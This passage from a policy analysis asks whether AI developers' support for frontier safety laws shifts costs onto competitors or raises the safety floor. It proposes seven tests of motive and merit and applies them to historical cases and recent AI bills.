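The day after Amodei's September essay, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the large American labs of asking to form "a cartel by any other name". In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them. Gomez has a business interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes with those labs to sell AI to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries.

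His best evidence comes from finance. In 1975 the American securities regulator designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules, but did not publish how other firms could qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Only three firms had that status 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

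Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. An evaluator could still be lenient with a company that might hire it again. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Anthropic's framework includes random assignment of evaluators, which would make leniency much less profitable.

Gomez's warning about a cartel is harder to reconcile with Cohere's interests. If the leading labs agreed to slow down and Cohere was too small to be covered, it would gain time to catch up. Cohere would lose if banks and ministries began to require a certificate that only the largest labs could easily get. That would be a real cost shift, but the certification rules would cause it, not the slowdown.

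In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies want immunity from the rules against collusion, a regulator of their own and federal law that overrides state law. She would rather strengthen liability, so that investors refuse to fund dangerous products, and let state officials and private citizens enforce the law too. Teachout has no AI company to protect, but she has long campaigned against monopolies and for stronger antitrust enforcement.

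Part of her charge applies to Anthropic. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The October draft would override some state laws, although Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by November Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas. Under such a law, a developer would still have to obey stricter state laws.

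Teachout also identifies liability as a cost that proposers have been slow to accept. Regular audits might cost a developer a few million dollars, while liability for a catastrophe could ruin it. Liability would not clearly favour the leading companies either, because the one with the most capable and widely used model may also be the most likely to cause great harm.

David Sacks's November charge of "regulatory capture" mainly concerned the burden of fixed costs on small companies. Sacks is a venture capitalist who has invested in many technology start-ups, and he advises a president who opposes such laws. His complaint is hard to apply directly to a plan that covers only companies at or near the frontier. It applies better to a new laboratory that raises billions before it sells anything, because Anthropic's $1 billion spending test would cover such a company. According to Lawfare, start-ups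 also dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the cost of compliance.

Two other critics focus on Anthropic's position in the market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) also allows that the calls for pacing may be sincere but argues that a slowdown would strategically benefit the leading labs. Neither point shows that the rule would leave the public worse off.

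Amodei had already written in September that supporting regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture, and that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to follow its mission. His usual reply about exempting small companies answers Sacks fairly well, but not Gomez, who objects to who writes the rules, or Teachout, who wants the existing rules to apply.

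## Tests for telling a cost shift from a higher safety floor

Nobody can settle the argument over Amodei's sincerity by guessing at his intentions. It is easier to check what a proposer does and what its rule would require, using seven tests:

1. Practice: Does outside evidence show that the proposer really follows the practice?
2. Lock-in: Would the rule stop the proposer from weakening the practice later?
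3. New duties: Does the proposer also support duties that it doesn't yet meet?
4. Merit: Would the rule be worth its total cost if every firm started from zero?
5. Method: Does the rule require a result, or the proposer's own way of getting there?
6. Sharing: Has the proposer shared the means of compliance?
7. Consistency: Does the proposer keep its position when its competitive standing changes?

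Only the merit test bears directly on whether the rule is good. The practice and method tests mainly show who would pay for it, and the other tests mainly provide evidence of motive.

### How often competition explains support for regulation

Some evidence suggests that companies support regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), studied which American companies lobbied for a 2009 climate bill that would have capped greenhouse gas emissions. The aluminium maker Alcoa, which had secured hydroelectric power for nearly 70 per cent of its smelting, vocally supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter depended on a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico.

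Kennard then looked for the same pattern among publicly traded companies in general, using location to estimate their costs because the bill would make electricity more expensive in places that relied on coal. Companies were more likely to lobby for the bill if many of their competitors were in such places. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of competitors there raised the chance of supportive lobbying by about 70 per cent, for example from 1 in 100 to 1.7 in 100. A company's own location made little difference.

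Kennard describes these results as purely correlational, and location is a crude guide to the costs of a company with factories in several states. The study is good reason to take a competitive motive seriously, but it can't show what motivates any particular company.

### What the proposer does now and could stop doing

If the proposer already follows the practice, a law requiring it probably adds little to the proposer's costs, which makes a cost shift more likely. Yandle (2008), in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, argues that a firm which gets its own practices imposed on competitors "will encounter no cost effects". His oldest example is the standard for cloth in Magna Carta, which matched the looms of London's weavers. But the proposer's use of the practice also shows legislators that at least one firm can afford it.

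The practice test can miss an advantage that comes from being better prepared. Alcoa could not already comply with a cap that didn't exist, and DuPont was still making CFCs when it asked for limits on them, but both were better prepared than many competitors. Published evidence may also be missing because a company keeps its practices secret, as with the security of model weights. The test's result can change after the proposer asks for a law, as Anthropic's did on outside reviews, so an observer should record what the proposer was doing when it first asked.

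The lock-in test shows whether the proposer would give up its option to relax its safety practices. Under SB 53, for example, a developer keeps most of that option. But a proposer that never expected to use the option loses little by giving it up. Legislators may also have good reason to leave a rule flexible. A law that locked in Anthropic's first safety policy, including its mistakes, would have done better on this test than a flexible law, but it would have been a worse rule.

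Observers should be cautious even when a company supports new duties, which looks like stronger evidence of good faith because the company is asking for a cost it doesn't yet bear. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman, 2019) describes how the chemical company Syngenta sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 2002 for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta considered too dangerous. Syngenta had once held the patent on that pesticide and been its only seller.

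Perlman also examined how US limits on pesticide residue on food changed between 1996 and 2015. According to Lab Manager's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains*, pesticide companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes even after she accounted for the pesticides' main safety characteristics. Companies lobbied for stricter limits on their own less profitable products.

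An AI developer could do something similar by supporting tough rules for a type of model it was about to retire. A developer that never releases its model weights would also give up nothing by supporting a ban on releasing them. The new-duties test is therefore most useful when the duty falls on products the proposer still expects to make money from and the bill has a real chance of passing.

### Starting every firm from zero

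In the invented example, the law's cost falls unevenly because Firm A already has a full safety programme and Firm B doesn't. If neither firm had one, each would pay $40 million a year for the programme and $3 million for legal overhead, a total of $86 million. If the two programmes would prevent $100 million of harm a year, the standard is worth having, regardless of which firm thought of it first or what A hopes to gain.

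A rule can therefore fail every test of motive and still deserve to become law. Motive still matters indirectly, because the proposer often supplies the evidence. Perlman shows how companies can get the standards they want through the scientific information they give regulators. If the $100 million estimate comes from A, and A does badly on the motive tests, legislators should have someone else check the figure before relying on it.

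The merit test can mislead because real firms already have some safety practices in place. In its *Competition assessment guidelines* (2023), Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, tells policymakers to compare a proposal with a baseline, which could be doing nothing. Under this approach, legislators would count only what the law changes. Suppose A's programme prevents $90 million of the harm because its models are more powerful, and A would certainly keep the programme without a law. The law then prevents at most the other $10 million, while adding $3 million to A's costs and $38 million to B's, so it isn't worth passing even though the standard is worth having.

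If B's models are the more dangerous ones, the comparison can give the opposite result. B's full programme might prevent $90 million of harm, most of which its thin programme doesn't prevent now, and the law would still add only $41 million in costs. Legislators need one comparison to judge the standard regardless of who adopted it first, and the other to judge what a law would add today.

Starting every firm from zero leaves harm to competition out of the calculation, because it assumes that all firms face the same costs and none gains an advantage. Legislators should therefore add that harm back in. The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) likewise recommends that governments weigh the benefits of a higher standard against its drawbacks, including any loss of variety and competition.

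The CMA's guidelines suggest that officials look for this harm by finding out whether the costs are fixed, how large they are compared with firms' annual sales, which firms might leave the market, and whether the remaining firms would still face enough competition.

Only some of what B and its customers lose belongs in the total. If A charges more because B has become weaker, the extra money is a loss to customers but a gain to A. The loss to society comes from products customers stop buying and improvements nobody makes because A faces less pressure. If those losses came to $10 million a year, the standard would cost $96 million and still be worth having, but at $20 million it would not be. A government that cares more about customers than about A's shareholders could count part of the price rise as well.

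Some shifts in sales are beneficial. Nyman and Begazo's *Standards and Competition*, a background paper for the World Bank, cites a study of Chilean manufacturers in which stricter standards moved sales from small firms to large ones. Welfare rose because low-quality firms left the market and larger, high-quality firms produced more.

A standard can also be so strict that it reduces safety. The OECD points out that expensive safety features may lead poorer drivers to keep older, more dangerous cars for longer. An AI law could have the same effect if it made new models so expensive that customers stayed with older ones with weaker safeguards.

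### The proposer's method and the means to comply

If a rule copies the proposer's method, competitors may have to reorganise their work while the proposer changes nothing. The CMA warns that requiring a particular technology favours firms that already use it. A product standard can also favour firms that already meet it, especially if one of them holds the patents, as Unocal did. The CMA therefore prefers rules that require a result, such as a limit on a car's emissions rather than on its engine size. Yandle ranks types of regulation by how much they restrict competition, with compulsory technologies the most restrictive and performance standards the least.

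A rule that requires a result rather than a method can still favor whoever proposes it. Yandle uses American fuel-economy rules to show how legislators can skew a performance standard by setting different targets for different products. The $15 hourly minimum wage that Amazon supported also required a result, and it was exactly what Amazon already paid.

Proving a result can also be expensive. Nyman and Begazo note that performance standards often require particularly costly testing equipment, which is hardest on small firms. Established firms may have years of data to help them predict and demonstrate their results. Nobody can directly measure how much an AI model raises the chance of a catastrophe, so legislators would have to name particular tests, which the leading developers may well have designed.

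Sharing the means of compliance matters because it reduces what a proposer can gain from its competitors' costs. In the earlier Cournot example, a rule that added 0.10 to the laggard's unit cost raised the proposer's profit from 0.111 to 0.134. If the proposer shared tools that halved the laggard's extra cost, its profit would rise only to about 0.123, so it would give up roughly half its gain.

A company that proposes a rule can appear to share more than it does. Unocal told California's regulator that its data were non-proprietary while its patent application was still pending. A published safety framework is useful to competitors, but they still need the staff and computing power to run the tests. A developer may also give away a test hoping that regulators will make it compulsory. But refusing to share can be innocent. For example, publishing detailed tests for biological weapons could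 help someone build one.

### When the proposer's position changes

Xcel Energy, the largest electricity supplier in Colorado, opposed a renewable energy standard that state voters approved in 2004. It then found that it could comply easily, while the standard placed a much heavier burden on its biggest competitors, which ran older and less efficient gas plants. By 2007, Kennard recounts, Xcel had joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard.

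Xcel's change of mind is consistent with a competitive motive, but the company had also learned that compliance was easier than it expected, which is a legitimate reason to support a rule. DuPont's reversal on CFCs is similarly ambiguous because new science and a commercial opportunity arrived at the same time.

*How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) applies the consistency test more systematically to American climate policy. It works out which policy would suit a company's profits, compares that with the company's public position, and checks whether the position changes with the political setting. General Motors, for example, accepted stricter fuel-economy rules under President Obama, sided with President Trump when his administration tried to relax them, and switched back soon after Trump lost the 2020 election. Its cars were still among the least fuel-efficient on the market,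 so politics is a better explanation than any change in its competitive position.

Vormedal and Meckling call support "sincere" when it matches a company's profit interest. A company that steadily backed a rule to hurt its competitors would therefore count as sincere, unlike in everyday usage, so steady support doesn't rule out a cost shift. Steady support is most informative when the company's competitive standing has changed but its position on the rule hasn't. For AI, the best evidence would be a leading developer that fell behind and kept asking for the same rule.

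### The cases compared

The table applies the tests to each rule and its main corporate supporter. "Yes" under "Practice" makes a cost shift more likely, because the supporter's added cost is probably low. "Yes" under "Merit" means that the rule is worth its total cost. "Yes" in any other column counts against a cost shift. "Neither" means that the rule sets neither a result nor a common method, because companies largely write their own plans. A dash means that the test doesn't apply. The table leaves out the White House promises of 2023 and 2026 because they aren't legally binding.

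| Rule and supporter | Practice | Lock-in | New duties | Merit | Result, not method | Sharing | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty (DuPont) | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Cleaner petrol (Unocal) | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | No | Unknown |
| 15-dollar wage (Amazon) | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | – | Unknown |
| Federal reporting rule (no company) | – | No | – | Unknown | – | – | – |
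| SB 1047 (Anthropic, cautiously) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| SB 53 (Anthropic) | Mostly | No | Partly | Unknown | Neither | Partly | Unknown |
| EU code (no single company) | – | Partly | – | Unknown | Partly | – | – |
| New York law (OpenAI) | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Neither | Partly | Unknown |
| Illinois law (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Partly | No | Yes | Unknown | Neither | Partly | Unknown |
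| SB 53 amendment (OpenAI) | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Federal plan (Anthropic) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Federal plan (OpenAI) | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
| Federal plan (Google) | Mostly | No | Partly | Unknown | Neither | Partly | Unknown |
| Federal plan (Meta) | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Neither | Partly | Unknown |

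DuPont fails the consistency test, but the treaty it supported probably passes the merit test easily. The company's reversal is a reason to examine why it wanted a slow transition and who would profit from the substitutes, but not to doubt that CFCs were destroying ozone.

The lock-in and new-duties tests give different results for Amazon. A federal minimum wage of 15 dollars would have stopped the company from cutting its lowest wage below that level, but would have required nothing new of it. The new-duties result seems more informative because Amazon's higher wages helped it keep workers, so it had little obvious reason to cut pay and would have lost little by giving up that option.

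The Illinois law has the opposite pattern. Its compulsory audits were probably a new duty for at least one of the companies that supported it, but the law only weakly locks in what companies promise. A company that finds an audit too demanding can promise less in its framework the following year. This limits how much the audits can cost the law's supporters, so their support is weaker evidence of good faith than it first appears.

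The practice and lock-in tests both suggest that supporting SB 53 cost Anthropic little. But a thin framework also costs little for a developer that lags on safety, so a low cost to a law's proposer doesn't show that the law shifted much cost to others.

Anthropic's federal plan gives mixed results because it combines different kinds of duties. Compulsory safety frameworks would cost Anthropic little, but the required wait before using a new model to help build the next one would probably burden it more than a developer that lags behind it. Critics and supporters can each pick the duty that suits their case, so it makes more sense to test each duty separately.

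### Reducing the cost shift without lowering the standard

Legislators who think a standard is worth having can often reduce the advantage it gives the proposer, for example by phasing it in. A laggard with two years to build a testing team can train its own staff instead of paying whatever it takes to hire A's. The public bears more risk in the meantime, so the delay should be no longer than laggards need.

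A phase-in can also protect the wrong firms. Grandfather clauses, for example, let existing firms follow old rules while newcomers must meet new ones. American air-pollution law treated new factories more strictly than old ones, and studies the OECD cites found that this discouraged companies from building new plants and kept older, dirtier ones running. An AI law should therefore set a fixed end date for the transition and give newcomers at least as much time as established developers. Legislators should also settle the standard at the start and delay only the date it takes effect. Otherwise the leading firm can use the delay to influence the standard, as Lutz and colleagues warned.

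Size thresholds help small firms, but not large firms that lag behind on safety. The CMA describes a British presumption that small firms should be exempt if a rule can achieve a large part of its benefits without them. That condition may not hold for AI, because a small developer with a powerful model could cause a disaster. A law could instead use the model's capability to decide who must run safety tests, and the company's revenue to decide how much paperwork it must file. The EU's code already does something like this for smaller firms.

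Shared tools can make the same standard cheaper to meet. In Portugal, port authorities in practice required each towing company to have a minimum number of tugboats, including enough to move the largest ships, even if those ships rarely came. The OECD suggested that companies could share equipment instead. Governments could also pay for a common testing facility so that each new AI developer doesn't have to build its own.

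Suppose such a facility would save B $10 million a year, while A keeps the system it has already built. B's added cost falls from $38 million to $28 million, and the gap between the firms falls from $35 million to $25 million. If A also uses the facility and saves the same amount, the gap stays at $35 million, although B's added cost still falls.

In Kennard's model, lowering the laggard's costs can lead to weaker regulation, because the leader gains less from the rule and lobbies less for it. A legislature that depends on the leader's support may therefore have to choose between a fairer law and one that is more likely to pass.

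Legislators can also set duties above what the leaders already do. If the law required a programme that cost $60 million instead of $40 million, A's added cost would rise from $3 million to $23 million, and B's from $38 million to $58 million. The gap would still be $35 million, but A would pay a substantial share of the added cost. If these were unit costs spread over equal sales, A's gain in the Cournot model would fall by roughly 60 per cent, and it would disappear if the programme cost $72 million.

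The stricter standard makes B's burden heavier, so it is a poor way to protect laggards. It also adds $20 million to each firm's costs, which is worthwhile only if it prevents at least another $40 million of harm. Model-weight security is a plausible place to start, because hardly any developer has published evidence of even basic protections and a theft could put a dangerous model in anyone's hands.
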